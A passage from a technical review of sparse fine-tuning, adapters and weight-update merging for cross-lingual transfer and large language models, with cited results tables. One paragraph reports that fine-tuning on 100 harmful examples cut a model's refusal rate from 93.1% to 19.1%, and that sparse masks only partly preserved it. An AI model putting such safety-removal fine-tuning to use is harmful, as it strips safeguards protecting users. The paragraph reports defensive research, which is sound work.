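2. Insert the English language adapter, freeze it, and train a task adapter on top of it with English labels.
3. To run the task in Quechua, replace the English language adapter with the Quechua one and keep the task adapter.

Another small component adjusts the vectors that represent words at the input and reverses the adjustment at the output. Pfeiffer and colleagues tested the full method with XLM-R Base on finding names of people, places and organisations in 16 languages, using each language in turn as the source. Its average F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed names and false alarms, was 38.2, compared with 32.6 for ordinary fine-tuning. Task adapters alone scored 29.8, so the gain came from the language-specific components.

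The extra layers for each language add about 7.4 million parameters to a model of 270 million. They also slow the model down and can act only on a layer's outputs, whereas a sparse update can change the attention weights and word vectors directly.

### Lottery Ticket Sparse Fine-Tuning

Ansell and colleagues produce each language or task module with their adapted lottery ticket procedure. They fine-tune the whole model θ, select the K weights that changed most, reset every weight to its pretrained value, and retrain only those K. The module is the resulting difference φ from the pretrained weights, and the unselected weights stay in use at their pretrained values. The search takes only one round because K is fixed in advance.

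To combine a task with a language, a program adds both differences to the pretrained weights, which gives the model F(·; θ + φ_task + φ_language). It then attaches the output layer trained with the task. In this invented model of five weights, K is two.

| Weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained value, θ | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 | −0.9 |
| After full fine-tuning on the task | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 1.1 | −0.3 |
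| Task update, φ_task | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Language update, φ_language | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Sum | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.8 |

Full fine-tuning moved weights 2 and 5 furthest, so the task update is allowed to change only those two. Retraining gives them slightly different values from the first run because the other three weights now stay fixed. The language update also changes weight 5, but in the opposite direction, so the two updates interfere. Task training set that weight to −0.5, but adding both updates to the original weights leaves it at −0.8, close to its starting value.

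### How much each part contributes

Ansell and colleagues used English as the source language throughout, with mBERT for three of the tasks and XLM-R Base for the fourth. Dependency parsing means finding the word that each word depends on, and the labelled score also requires the right type of relation. The last task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and random guessing is right about a third of the time. The table gives average scores over the target languages, each at the method's best module size.

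| Method | Parts of speech | Parsing (labelled) | Names | Sentence inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse updates, weights that changed most | 71.1 | 37.8 | 71.7 | 51.4 |
| Sparse updates, random weights | 69.2 | 33.9 | – | – |
| MAD-X adapters | 68.6 | 34.1 | 69.9 | 49.5 |
| Bias terms only | 58.1 | 23.9 | 54.9 | 38.3 |
| Sparse task update, no language update | 51.3 | 19.9 | 55.3 | 39.9 |

Adding the language update raises part-of-speech accuracy by 19.8 points and the parsing score by 17.9. Choosing the weights by how much they changed, instead of at random, accounts for only 1.9 and 3.9 of those points, so updates to random weights get about 90% of the full gain in part-of-speech tagging and almost 80% in parsing.

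Selecting which weights to update explains the lead over adapters on these two tasks, though. Random sparse updates score about the same as MAD-X, 0.6 points higher on one task and 0.2 lower on the other. The lead also held against published adapters that had been trained for much longer.

Results for individual languages varied widely around the averages. In Maltese, which was not in mBERT's pretraining data, the language update raised part-of-speech accuracy from 32.6% to 80.6%. In Arabic, which was in that data, it lowered accuracy from 70.6% to 68.7%. Over Arabic, Japanese and Chinese together it made almost no difference (63.4% with and 63.5% without), presumably because the model had already learned these languages well.

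The row for bias terms, the constants that each unit adds to its sum, comes from a method that trains only these terms, which make up 0.047% of mBERT's weights. On Arabic, Japanese and Chinese, this method was the best at tagging parts of speech, with 64.3%, but it did far worse than the others on languages that the model had to learn almost from nothing. Adding a language seems to require changing many more weights than adding a task.

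Training the task update on several source languages helped more than carefully choosing which weights to update. With eleven source languages instead of English alone, the labelled parsing score rose from 37.8 to 47.6. Each batch came from one language, with that language's update applied. Some of the gain may come from the additional training data, since Ansell and colleagues did not hold the amount constant.

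### A test by another group

In *Distilling Efficient Language-Specific Models for Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2023), the same group describes sparse updates as somewhat better than adapters for this kind of transfer. A different group, Dione, Adelani and colleagues, found the opposite in *MasakhaPOS* (2023). They labelled parts of speech in 20 African languages and compared the methods on AfroXLMR-base, a version of XLM-R with further training on African languages. With English as the source, adapters reached 66.0%, sparse updates 63.4% and ordinary fine-tuning 52.6%. Adapters had a similar lead with Romanian as the source.

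The adapters' lead came from the eight Bantu languages, where they were ahead by an average of 6.8 points, including 11 points in both isiXhosa and isiZulu. In the other twelve languages, sparse updates were ahead by about 0.3 points. In isiXhosa and Kiswahili, the sparse method scored exactly the same as ordinary fine-tuning, which suggests that its language updates had no effect there. The presence of both languages in AfroXLMR's training data can't be the whole reason, since adapters improved the scores for both.

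Adapters were more sensitive to a shortage of text. When Dione and colleagues used Wolof as the source and trained its language module on only 2.5 MB of news text, adapters scored 45.2%, ordinary fine-tuning 48.1%, and sparse updates 64.8%. Adding 2.7 MB of Wikipedia text raised the adapters' score to 65.7%. Neither method is better everywhere, but sparse updates look safer for a language with very little text.

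### Density, overlap and interference

Ansell and colleagues tested whether sparsity matters by training language and task updates at densities from 5% to 100% and trying every combination, on parsing in five languages and on finding names in five others. Scores fell markedly when the updates changed more than about 30% of the weights. Ansell's team suggests that denser updates overlap more and so interfere with each other.

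If two updates use random masks that each select a share d of the weights, their expected overlap is a share d² of the weights. The counts below are for mBERT, which has about 177 million weights. Its language updates each change 4.3% of them, or 7.6 million.

| Density of each update | Share of the model that both change | Number of weights that both change | Share of one update that the other also changes |
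|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 0.18% | 330,000 | 4.3% |
| 30% | 9% | 16 million | 30% |

Making the updates seven times as dense therefore gives 49 times as many shared weights. If the directions of change are independent, the two updates move about half of these weights in opposite directions, as with weight 5 in the toy model.

Real masks are not random, but Ansell and colleagues found that they overlap little between most pairs of languages, with Mandarin and Cantonese the one clear exception. They warn against concluding from this that each language has its own sub-network. Many sets of weights may work equally well, and the procedure may pick one of them more or less arbitrarily. The good results for randomly chosen weights fit that view.

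They also point out that overfitting could explain the drop above 30% density, because a denser update has more capacity to memorise its training data. Raising the density increases both overlap and capacity. Forcing two dense updates to use different weights would separate the explanations, because it would remove the overlap without reducing the capacity.

Some evidence suggests that counting the weights two updates share is a poor way to judge how much they interact. *Sparse High Rank Adapters* (2024) measures interaction by the size of the matrix product A₁ᵀA₂, where A₁ and A₂ are the changes each update makes to one layer. For scattered masks, overlapping and non-overlapping updates gave similar values. Two updates can interact without sharing a weight if they change different weights of the same unit. If weights 2 and 3 in the toy model feed one unit and both inputs are 1, the task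 update raises the unit's sum by 0.3 and the language update raises it by another 0.5. Sparse updates still interacted much less than dense ones on this measure, so sparsity may help simply by keeping the total change small.

Adding two updates also requires that both start from the same pretrained weights. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), addition relies on the updates pointing in roughly perpendicular directions and on linear mode connectivity between the fine-tuned models, the property that Frankle and colleagues used to test stability.

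### Details that can spoil the result

mBERT uses the same matrix to turn words into vectors at the input and to score possible words at the output. Full fine-tuning on a language's text changed this matrix so much that it contained the vast majority of the K selected weights, and the resulting updates did worse on later tasks. Ansell and colleagues fixed this by splitting the matrix into two copies and freezing the one at the output. They also froze the normalisation layers and added a penalty on how far weights move from their pretrained values.

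The task update also needs the right starting point. Before training it, they add the English language update to the model, and afterwards they subtract it again:

φ_task = θ′ − (θ + φ_English),

where θ′ is the model after task training. Without this step, the task update probably has to include some adaptation to English, which then stays in the model when someone adds the update for Quechua. In early experiments the step was worth 2 to 3 points. It made less difference in later work by Simon and Jyothi (2025), in *DEFT-X*, where leaving it out lowered the scores of the same method by 0.6 points on each of two tasks.

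Another risk is training for too long in the first run, before the selection. Full fine-tuning overfits more easily than sparse training, and performance starts to fall in the target language before it does in English, so checking on English examples doesn't catch the problem in time. For three of the four tasks, Ansell and colleagues therefore limited the first run to 3 epochs, compared with 10 for the sparse phase.

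*Natural language processing for African languages* (2025), a thesis that applies both methods, warns that a language module trained on one kind of text may transfer poorly to a task that uses another kind. Dione and colleagues trained their language modules on news because their test sentences came from news.

### What an update takes to store

A sparse update has to store the positions of the weights it changes as well as their new values. With 32 bits for each value and 32 for each position, a language update with 7.6 million values takes 61 MB. An adapter with the same number of values takes 30 MB, because the positions of its values are fixed and don't need to be stored.

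The positions of the updated weights can take much less space. A plain mask with one bit per weight takes 22 MB for mBERT, and the entropy formula for masks gives a theoretical minimum of about 5.7 MB at 4.3% density. At that minimum, the whole update would take about 36 MB, only slightly more than the adapter.

Sparse updates save more space when they change fewer weights. In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning with Diff Pruning*, Guo, Rush and Kim (2020) changed 0.5% of BERT-large's weights for each task. Storing the values and positions of those changes took 13.6 MB, compared with 49 MB for an adapter that added 3.6% more parameters and 1,297 MB for a full copy of the model.

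If all four tasks and 35 languages used mBERT, storing all 40 modules in the simple 64-bit format would take about 2.6 GB, allowing a generous 14.2 million values for each task. The 140 fully fine-tuned models would take 99 GB.

Adding sparse updates to a model's weights doesn't slow the model down, but the resulting weights work for only one combination of updates. A batch that mixes Hausa and Igbo sentences therefore needs two sets of weights. With adapters, both languages can share the large model, and only the small adapter layers change.

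### Better ways to choose the weights

Guo and colleagues had already tried a procedure similar to the lottery ticket one a year earlier, as a baseline. They fine-tuned all of BERT-large, kept the largest 0.5% of the changes and trained those further without first resetting them to zero. This averaged 75.5 on the GLUE language tests, compared with 80.6 for full fine-tuning. Their own method, diff pruning, learns which weights to change and by how much at the same time, with a penalty on the expected number of changed weights. Its best version also scored 80.6 while changing 0.5% of the weights, but training took 1.5 to 2 times as long per batch. Picking the largest changes may therefore be a poor rule when very few weights can change, although the lottery ticket procedure changes about ten times as many. Guo and colleagues did not test whether their updates could be added together.

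Simon and Jyothi kept the lottery ticket procedure but cleaned up the changes before choosing among them. Their method, DeFTX, uses singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength. In the matrix with rows (0.4, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.1), for example, the second row is half the first, so a single pattern describes all four numbers. Changes that belong to strong patterns are more likely to reflect something the model learned, and weak patterns are more likely to be noise. The steps are:

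1. Fine-tune the whole model and compute the change in each weight matrix.
2. Keep the strongest patterns, for example the first 100.
3. From what is left over, keep only the largest 5% of the entries.
4. Add the two parts together and select the K largest changes.
5. Return all weights to their pretrained values and retrain the selected ones.

The table gives average scores for XLM-R Base on sentiment in five Indonesian languages and on sentence inference in ten indigenous languages of the Americas.

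| Method | Sentiment (F1) | Sentence inference (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| MAD-X | 75.8 | 49.5 |
| Lottery Ticket Sparse Fine-Tuning | 80.2 | 51.0 |
| DeFTX, best setting | 81.4 | 51.3 |

The gains over the lottery ticket procedure are small. The sentiment test has 400 sentences per language, so 1.2 points correspond to roughly 25 sentences out of 2,000. The result also depends on the number of patterns kept. With 200 instead of 100, the sentiment score was 80.0, slightly below that of the lottery ticket procedure. There is no rule for choosing the number in advance.

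Using the selected changes without the retraining in step 5 lowered the sentiment score from 81.4 to 70.8. Each weight's change during full fine-tuning depends on the changes to all the other weights, so a small subset of the changes works badly until it is retrained.

Skipping the selection as well and adding the cleaned-up changes in full gave a score of 79.2, only a point below ordinary sparse updates. The full updates change nearly every weight, so the language and task updates overlap almost completely, but in this case, at least, the overlap did little harm. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that dense updates fail because they change the same weights, unless the cleaning had already removed most of the conflicts.

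Simon and Jyothi tested only classification, on models that read text but don't generate it. Their updates for different languages each change 2.8% of the weights and overlap by about 5%. If the 5% is the share of one update's weights that the other also changes, it is nearly twice what chance would give, though still small.

### Dense updates, and tasks beyond translation between languages

Ha Xuan, Le and Tran-Truong (2026), in *DeltaMerge-LowRes*, tested adding updates trained with LoRA, which trains two small matrices for each large weight matrix and adds their product to it. The product changes almost every entry, so these updates take little space to store but are dense when applied. They trained language updates on unlabelled text and task updates on 256 labelled English examples, then combined them in several ways for African languages.

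One method uses an existing rule called TIES, which trims each update to its largest 20% of entries. If the two updates change the same weight in opposite directions, the rule keeps only the larger change. In the toy model, it would keep the task's +0.4 for weight 5 and drop the language's −0.3.

| | Topic classification | Names | Question answering | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task update alone | 52.9 | 66.5 | 19.7 | 13.8 |
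| Plain sum | 52.6 | 66.6 | 21.3 | 12.6 |
| Sum without conflicting signs | 52.1 | 66.0 | 22.1 | 18.6 |

On classification and names, the language update added nothing under either rule, whereas Ansell and colleagues found gains of 16 points or more on names. Possible reasons include that XLM-R had already seen Hausa and Swahili in pretraining, that the LoRA updates held far fewer numbers than the sparse ones, and that the task update came from a model without an English language update.

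The rule for combining updates mattered for summaries. In Yoruba, the task update alone scored 18.9, the plain sum 10.6 and the sum without conflicting signs 17.8, so removing conflicts recovered most of the loss, but adding the language update still did not help. In Amharic, the score rose from 2.1 to 11.6, though the summaries were still poor. Ha Xuan and colleagues ran the task-only and plain-sum versions of the summary test only once each, and the gain in question answering is smaller than the uncertainty of the individual measurements. They did not compare these results with fine-tuning a single model on both kinds of data.

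The same arithmetic applies to any pair of tasks. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) tests sparse updates on image and language tasks, adding updates to combine tasks and subtracting an update to remove one. One of its baselines, LoTA, selects weights using the lottery ticket method.

*CASS* (2026) deals with interference by assigning each task's update a separate part of the weights. Its main version masks each finished update before adding it to the others. A second version applies the masks during fine-tuning, so the updates are separate from the start. All the updates are active together in the merged model, whereas PackNet runs one task at a time.

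## Choosing which weights of a large language model to retrain

The language-transfer experiments used models with fewer than 300 million weights, mostly to label text. Chatbots and coding assistants generate text using models with billions of weights. Developers often teach such a model one skill after another, or train separate copies and merge them, and either way training for one skill can damage another. Retraining only a small share of the weights might limit the damage, if that share is enough to learn a hard skill and finding it doesn't take too much computation.

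### Lottery Ticket Adaptation

*Lottery Ticket Adaptation* (Panda, Isik and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, open language models with about seven and eight billion weights, using much the same procedure as Ansell and colleagues. The method, LoTA, usually trains all the weights for one epoch, then retrains the 10% that changed most.

The table gives the scores after three epochs of training. The win rate is how often GPT-4, acting as judge, picks the model's answer over its own.

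| Model | Method | Following instructions (win rate) | Reasoning | School maths | Database queries | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Full fine-tuning | 19.0 | 83.5 | 59.8 | 98.9 | 52.0 |
| Mistral | LoRA | 15.3 | 86.8 | 57.0 | 98.9 | 52.9 |
| Mistral | LoTA | 19.0 | 87.5 | 59.3 | 98.9 | 52.9 |
| Llama 3 | Full fine-tuning | 17.6 | 84.8 | 63.4 | 99.4 | 53.6 |
| Llama 3 | LoRA | 14.2 | 84.1 | 62.3 | 98.7 | 52.3 |
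| Llama 3 | LoTA | 18.0 | 84.4 | 63.2 | 99.0 | 52.3 |

LoTA roughly matches full fine-tuning on every task. It clearly beats LoRA only at following instructions, where the gap of almost four points is several times the measurement error. In a second comparison, with one epoch of training, LoTA scored 53.5% on school maths and LoRA scored 46.3%. But LoTA had also used an epoch to choose its mask, so it needed about twice the computation.

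On instruction following, win rates ranged only from 18.2 to 19.5 at densities between 10% and 100%, but fell to 13.1 at 1%. Choosing the mask in two stages, first 10% of the weights and then 1%, raised the win rate to 17.4. Repeated pruning has a similar advantage over one-shot pruning at high sparsity.

Panda and colleagues also tested how much the choice of mask matters on the hardest task. Compared with a mask from the full dataset, a mask from a tenth of the data lowered the win rate by 4.2%, one from a hundredth lowered it by 10%, and a random mask lowered it by 20%. The text implies that these are relative drops. If so, retraining a random tenth of the weights scored about 15.2, the same as LoRA, the most common alternative.

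### Avoiding the full fine-tuning run

The first step of LoTA takes as much memory as full fine-tuning because it needs a gradient for every weight, and usually a running average of past gradients as well. A single training step can be enough to choose a usable mask, though it still needs gradients for the whole model. On school maths, a mask chosen this way gave 56.1%, compared with 59.3% for the usual mask. Panda and colleagues say 56.1% beats any LoRA result, but their own figure for LoRA after three epochs is 57.0%.

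In 2024 Ansell's group published a method for large language models that keeps the update sparse throughout training. *Exploring Sparse Adapters for Scalable Merging of Parameter Efficient Experts* (Arnob, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes it as growing and dropping weights. The method works like RigL, except that it keeps the rest of the pretrained model in place and drops the weights that have moved least from their pretrained values, not the smallest ones.

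Arnob and colleagues propose an alternative that trains only the attention matrices, which hold just under a quarter of the model's weights:

1. Set all the changes to zero and let every weight in these matrices train.
2. During the first epoch, score each weight every 100 steps by multiplying its change so far by its current gradient, and keep the highest-scoring ones.
3. Fix the mask after the first epoch and train the selected weights for four more.

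They justify the score by saying it favours weights whose gradients keep pointing the same way. With the usual sign convention, however, training moves a weight against its gradient, so a steady gradient makes the product of the gradient and the weight's change negative. The formula as printed would favour weights whose latest update opposes the change made so far. The method may work for a different reason from the one they give.

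One test of sparse updates used Phi-3-mini, a language model with 3.8 billion weights, fine-tuned separately on 20 language tasks. Rouge-L measured the overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. Updating only 1% of the attention weights gave a higher score than full fine-tuning. Scores rose as the share of attention weights allowed to change increased to half, then fell.

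They also compared five selection rules, including growing and dropping, within the same training procedure. For a single task, the choice of rule made a difference of less than two points, with average scores ranging from 75.9 to 77.5. The rule that Panda and Ansell had used, which keeps the largest changes, scored 77.3.

### The weights that reinforcement learning changes

Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed 5–30% of a model's weights across ten models and seven training algorithms, with every weight free to change. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, changed 85–94%.

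The difference seems to come mainly from the training text. In reinforcement learning, a model usually trains on answers it wrote itself, or on text similar to what it would write, so its weights need to change little to make such answers more likely. When researchers fine-tuned a model with supervision on its own correct answers, 91.2% of its weights stayed the same. Reinforcement learning on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged.

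The number format may exaggerate the sparsity. All the models store their weights in a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. A weight near 0.1 can change only in steps of about 0.0005, so saving the model rounds away smaller changes. Near 0.001, the steps are 64 times smaller. Rounding can't be the whole explanation, since supervised fine-tuning changed most weights despite using the same format, but it could hide many small changes to large weights.

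Mukherjee and colleagues then reset a model to its starting point and retrained only the weights that had ended the original run with different values. The model scored 72.2% on a set of competition maths problems, against 69.8% for the original run, and ended with almost the same weights as in that run. This is weaker evidence for a special sub-network than it looks, because freezing the other weights prevented only temporary changes, where a weight moves during training but returns to its starting value. In one run, such changes affected 8% of the weights. A stricter test would compare retraining these weights with retraining a random set of the same size.

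Which weights change is somewhat consistent across runs. Two runs that differed only in their random seed each changed 36.7% of the weights. About 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with the 36.7% expected by chance. When the data and algorithm also differed, the overlap was still more than twice that expected by chance. Some of this agreement may again come from rounding, because the same small weights register changes most easily in every run.

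### Random masks

Even when certain weights are preferred, training may not need them. Xu and Zhang (2024) reported that fine-tuning a random 0.001% of a model's weights matched full fine-tuning on language-understanding tasks. *The Quest for Winning Tickets in Low-Rank Adapters* (Damirchi, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) retested this on larger models. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

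| Model | Method | Film reviews | Pronouns | Yes-or-no questions | Cause and effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | Full fine-tuning | 94.7 | 63.5 | 62.2 | 87.0 |
| Llama 2, 7B | Random 0.001% | 95.5 | 64.4 | 58.7 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Full fine-tuning | 96.0 | 64.9 | 89.3 | 90.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Random 0.001% | 95.3 | 64.5 | 85.2 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | Full fine-tuning | 96.3 | 80.0 | 90.7 | 100.0 |
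| Qwen2.5, 14B | Random 0.001% | 96.1 | 70.2 | 88.6 | 98.0 |

Retraining a random 0.001% of the weights is enough for some simple tasks and too little for others. It matches full fine-tuning on film reviews in all three models, but falls short on yes-or-no questions in all three, and by 10 to 14 points in two other cases.

*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* extends the idea to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Its experiments use Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, trained on maths problems or on sorting lists of names. The researchers drew 20 random masks, each covering 1% of the weights, and trained a model with each. Nearly all of these models did as well as or better than a model with all its weights trained. The average overlap between two masks was 0.005, where 1 would mean identical masks. Masks of this size would overlap that much by chance, but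 the low overlap rules out an essential set of weights shared by all the successful masks.

With five masks at each density, performance stayed close to that of full training when as little as 0.05% of the weights were trained, and dropped sharply at about 0.01%, or 49,000 weights in the smaller model. The positions of the weights mattered in that training only the first layer or only the last did worse than training the same number of weights spread at random through the model.

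These results seem to conflict with the 20% loss from random masks in LoTA. The learning rate is one likely reason. The reinforcement learning experiments used a rate of 0.000001 for full training, 0.0001 for 1% of the weights and 0.001 for 0.1%. When fewer weights can move, each has to move further. Panda and colleagues trained LoTA with the settings they had tuned for full fine-tuning, which probably put random masks at a disadvantage. The tasks also differ, and following open-ended instructions may require more change to a model than sorting names.

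### Masks inside LoRA adapters

To make LoRA's dense updates sparse, Damirchi and colleagues masked rows of B and columns of A, the two small matrices that LoRA trains. This leaves whole rows and columns of the large weight matrix unchanged. Their method, Partial-LoRA, first decides how much of each layer to train:

1. Measure the pretrained model's accuracy on a few labelled examples.
2. Rank the layer's rows and columns by how much they contribute to its strongest patterns, and switch off the least important ones until accuracy falls below 90% of its starting value.
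3. Record the share still in use as the layer's density.
4. Choose rows and columns at random with that density, and train only those parts of the adapter.

The ranking determines only how many rows and columns to train. To check whether the ranking was useful, they also trained exactly the rows and columns it selected, and then exactly the ones it left out. The results are averages over seven image datasets for CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

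| Parts of the adapter trained | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All (ordinary LoRA) | 81.4% |
| Those the ranking picked | 81.5% |
| A random choice with the same density in each layer | 81.8% |
| Those the ranking rejected | 81.1% |

Damirchi and colleagues conclude that the density of each layer matters more than the exact weights. The results clearly support the point about exact weights, since a random choice did as well as a careful one, but the evidence on density is weaker. The rejected parts are a larger share of the adapter than the selected ones, yet the two did almost equally well. In another test on pet photographs, giving every layer the same density worked across a wide range of sparsities. Nearly any reasonable mask seems to work on these small image tasks. The random choice and the rejected parts differed by more than two points only on aircraft photographs.

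On language tasks, Partial-LoRA trained 82% fewer parameters than LoRA on average and kept roughly the same accuracy. In Llama 3.1, it scored 88.0% on the cause-and-effect test, compared with 76.0% for a uniformly random mask, with only slightly more parameters (92,000 against 80,000). This is better evidence that how the trained parameters are divided between layers can matter, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect because Partial-LoRA also masks whole rows and columns of an adapter.

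Kowsher and colleagues make a similar claim for SliceFine's blocks of rows or columns, and both claims depend on the frozen weights staying in use.

### Why a random choice can be enough

The usual explanation is that a useful update has few dimensions. A model may have billions of weights, but if only a few kinds of change to its behaviour matter for a task, retraining any of many different sets of weights can produce them.

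Suppose a task requires raising two output scores by 1 each. Raising weight 1 by one unit changes the two scores by 1 and 0.5, and raising weight 4 by one unit changes them by −0.3 and 1. Raising weight 1 by 1.13 and weight 4 by 0.43 then gives the required result. Weights 2 and 5, whose effects are (0.8, −0.6) and (0.2, 0.9), give the same result when raised by 0.83 and 1.67, even though the two pairs share no weights. A pair fails only if its two weights' effects lie along the same line.

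For reinforcement learning, *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* gives another reason to expect a small number of dimensions. Each training step is allowed to change the model's behaviour only slightly, and that behaviour is sensitive to only a few directions of change. The proof also assumes that no single weight dominates any of these directions, because a random mask might miss that weight. In the 0.5-billion-weight model, the gradients for the sorting task had an effective dimension of about 44.

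Forty-four directions are far too few to explain where random masks fail. The theory requires somewhat more than 44 trainable weights, but performance had already collapsed at 49,000. Different steps may need different directions, but even 150 steps with 44 new directions each would add up to only 6,600. The measurement supports the general idea, but it can't predict how large a mask a task needs.

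It also appears to contradict Mukherjee and colleagues, who found that the total changes from reinforcement learning had at least 99% of the maximum possible rank. Rank is the number of independent patterns needed to describe a matrix exactly. Both findings can be right, because a matrix whose patterns have strengths of 10, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 has full rank, but nearly all of its effect comes from one pattern. The two studies also measured different quantities, with Mukherjee and colleagues measuring the accumulated change and the other study measuring the gradients.

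Random masks have several practical limits, most of which *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* acknowledges:

- The largest model had 1.5 billion weights, and the tasks were short maths and sorting problems. Longer or more varied tasks may need more trainable weights.
- Each density needed its own learning rate, so a user has to search for one.
- Training collapsed more often with sparse masks than with full training.
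- The program still computes gradients for every weight and then discards 99% of them. It saves memory on the optimizer's running averages but avoids little of the computation.

The experiments also do not test whether a mask that is good enough for learning one skill makes the model forget others. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* conjectures that random masks will cause more forgetting than ordinary reinforcement learning, because they may include weights that earlier skills depend on.

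### Teaching skills one after another

Panda and colleagues tested how much Mistral forgets by teaching it to follow instructions and then training it further. LoTTO, their method that best limited forgetting, freezes the weights that the first skill changed, runs the usual search among the rest, and trains only the weights it selects. If each skill uses 10% of the weights, the model can hold ten skills. They suggest that using 1% per skill would allow a hundred, but 1% gave clearly worse results in their tests.

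| Training after instruction following | Method for instructions, then for the new task | Win rate afterwards (19.0 before) | Score on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | Full, full | 15.2 | 58.3 |
| School maths | Full, LoRA | 14.1 | 55.5 |
| School maths | LoTA, full | 17.7 | 58.7 |
| School maths | LoTA, LoTTO | 17.8 | 59.1 |
| Reasoning | Full, full | 0.2 | 82.3 |
| Reasoning | LoTA, LoTTO | 16.5 | 83.7 |
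| Maths, science questions and queries | Full, full | 0.5 | 75.0 |
| Maths, science questions and queries | LoTA, full | 11.5 | 75.4 |
| Maths, science questions and queries | LoTA, LoTTO | 15.9 | 73.8 |

Full fine-tuning on reasoning almost wiped out the model's ability to follow instructions, while LoTTO kept most of it. LoRA did not protect that ability from school maths training, and it learned the maths less well. Panda and colleagues chose the LoTTO mask using school maths data and reused it for the other tasks, so the mask did not need to fit the new task closely.

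Learning the first skill with a sparse update helped preserve it even when the second round of training could change every weight. Panda and colleagues attribute this protection to small sets of weights being less likely to overlap, but that can't apply when the second set is the whole model. Another possible reason is that a sparse update makes larger changes to fewer weights, which the small changes from later training may not undo.

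The LoTTO results also show that using separate weights for each skill is not enough to stop new training from harming earlier skills. Training on the new task left the weights of the instruction update unchanged, yet the win rate still fell by 1.2 to 3.1 points, so all of that loss must come from changes elsewhere in the model. PackNet avoids this problem by switching off weights trained for later tasks, whereas LoTTO keeps all the updates active at once.

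The loss was larger for safety. The instruction-trained model refused 93.1% of a set of harmful requests. After full fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, it refused 19.1%, compared with 63.4% when LoTA followed by LoTTO was used. Panda and colleagues suggest that a company that lets customers fine-tune its model on its own servers could impose the mask. They do not offer this as a defence against deliberate attacks, because anyone who has the weights can retrain them without the mask.

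### Merging two or three skills

Panda and colleagues also trained updates separately and merged them with the TIES rule. They searched for the best amount of trimming for fully fine-tuned models, but did not trim the LoTA updates further.

| Merged with instruction following | Method | Win rate (19.0 alone) | Other tasks | Other tasks trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | Full updates | 6.9 | 59.1 | 59.8 |
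| School maths | Sparse updates | 15.1 | 58.4 | 59.8 |
| Summaries | Full updates | 8.1 | 47.0 | 52.0 |
| Summaries | Sparse updates | 15.4 | 52.7 | 52.0 |
| Maths and summaries | Full updates | 7.6 | 49.7 | 55.9 |
| Maths and summaries | Sparse updates | 13.1 | 46.6 | 55.9 |

When two skills were combined, sparse updates kept far more of the ability to follow instructions than full updates did, and lost little or nothing on the other task. With three skills, sparse updates lost about nine points on maths and summaries, more than full updates did. A mix of a full update for instructions and sparse updates for the other two skills scored 55.0 on maths and summaries but only 10.7 on instructions, and no combination was best on every task.

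The masks for different tasks overlap considerably. This helped in sequential training, where one mask could serve several new tasks, but it hurts merging, because separate training runs cannot leave weights free for each other. Random masks that share no weights would solve this, but would bring the 20% loss on instruction following.

*LoRI* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) reduces the overlap between LoRA adapters. It gives each task a fixed random matrix A and trains only B, while a task-specific mask holds 90% of B's entries at zero. The masks for two tasks overlap by about 1%, as expected for independent masks that each keep 10% of the entries. The random matrices also help, because they make the adapters respond to nearly unrelated combinations of the inputs. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. Two updates could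 therefore change the same weights without interfering much, which fits the earlier evidence that shared weights are a poor measure of interaction.

### Merging twenty

Arnob and colleagues merged the updates for all 20 of their tasks. Each update could change 10% of the attention weights. Where several updates changed the same weight, they averaged the changes, and where only one did, they kept it in full. For example, if one task raises a weight by 0.4 and another lowers it by 0.3, the merged change is +0.05. They tested the merged model on the 20 training tasks and ten new ones, and compared it with a single model trained on all 20 datasets together.

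| Method | 20 training tasks | 10 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on all tasks | 77.2 | 54.0 |
| Sparse updates, averaged | 51.4 | 43.1 |
| Sparse updates in 16 × 16 blocks, averaged | 50.4 | 43.6 |
| Full updates, merged with TIES | 50.2 | 46.2 |
| LoRA updates, averaged | 46.0 | 44.0 |
| Full updates, averaged | 45.3 | 39.0 |

Among the merged models, sparse updates did best on the training tasks, but only by about a point over full updates merged with TIES. The full updates with TIES did better on new tasks. Every merged model scored far below the model trained on all the training tasks. Used alone, the sparse updates scored 77.5 on average, and merging them cut that score by a third.

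To find the source of the loss, Arnob and colleagues took the merged update and, for each task, kept only the weights in that task's own mask. The average score fell from 77.5 with each task's original update to about 61.6, a 20.6% drop caused by other tasks changing the same weights. Restoring the rest of the merged update lowered the average to 51.4, a further drop of 13.1% of the original score.

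The large loss from shared weights is expected with so many updates. If a random 10% of the attention weights were retrained for each of 20 tasks, 86% (1 − 0.9¹⁹) of the weights retrained for one task would also be retrained for at least one other. The merged update would change 88% of the attention weights, so it would hardly be sparse. At 1% density, only 17% of a task's weights would be shared, but each task would have fewer weights to learn with. Arnob and colleagues found that 10% density worked best after merging.

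The choice of weights mattered little when each update was used alone on a single task, where the five selection rules scored within 1.6 points of each other. It mattered more after the updates were merged, when the rules were up to 5.2 points apart.

| Selection rule | One task | 20 tasks merged | 10 new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change times gradient | 77.5 | 51.4 | 43.0 |
| The same, ignoring the sign | 75.9 | 49.5 | 43.2 |
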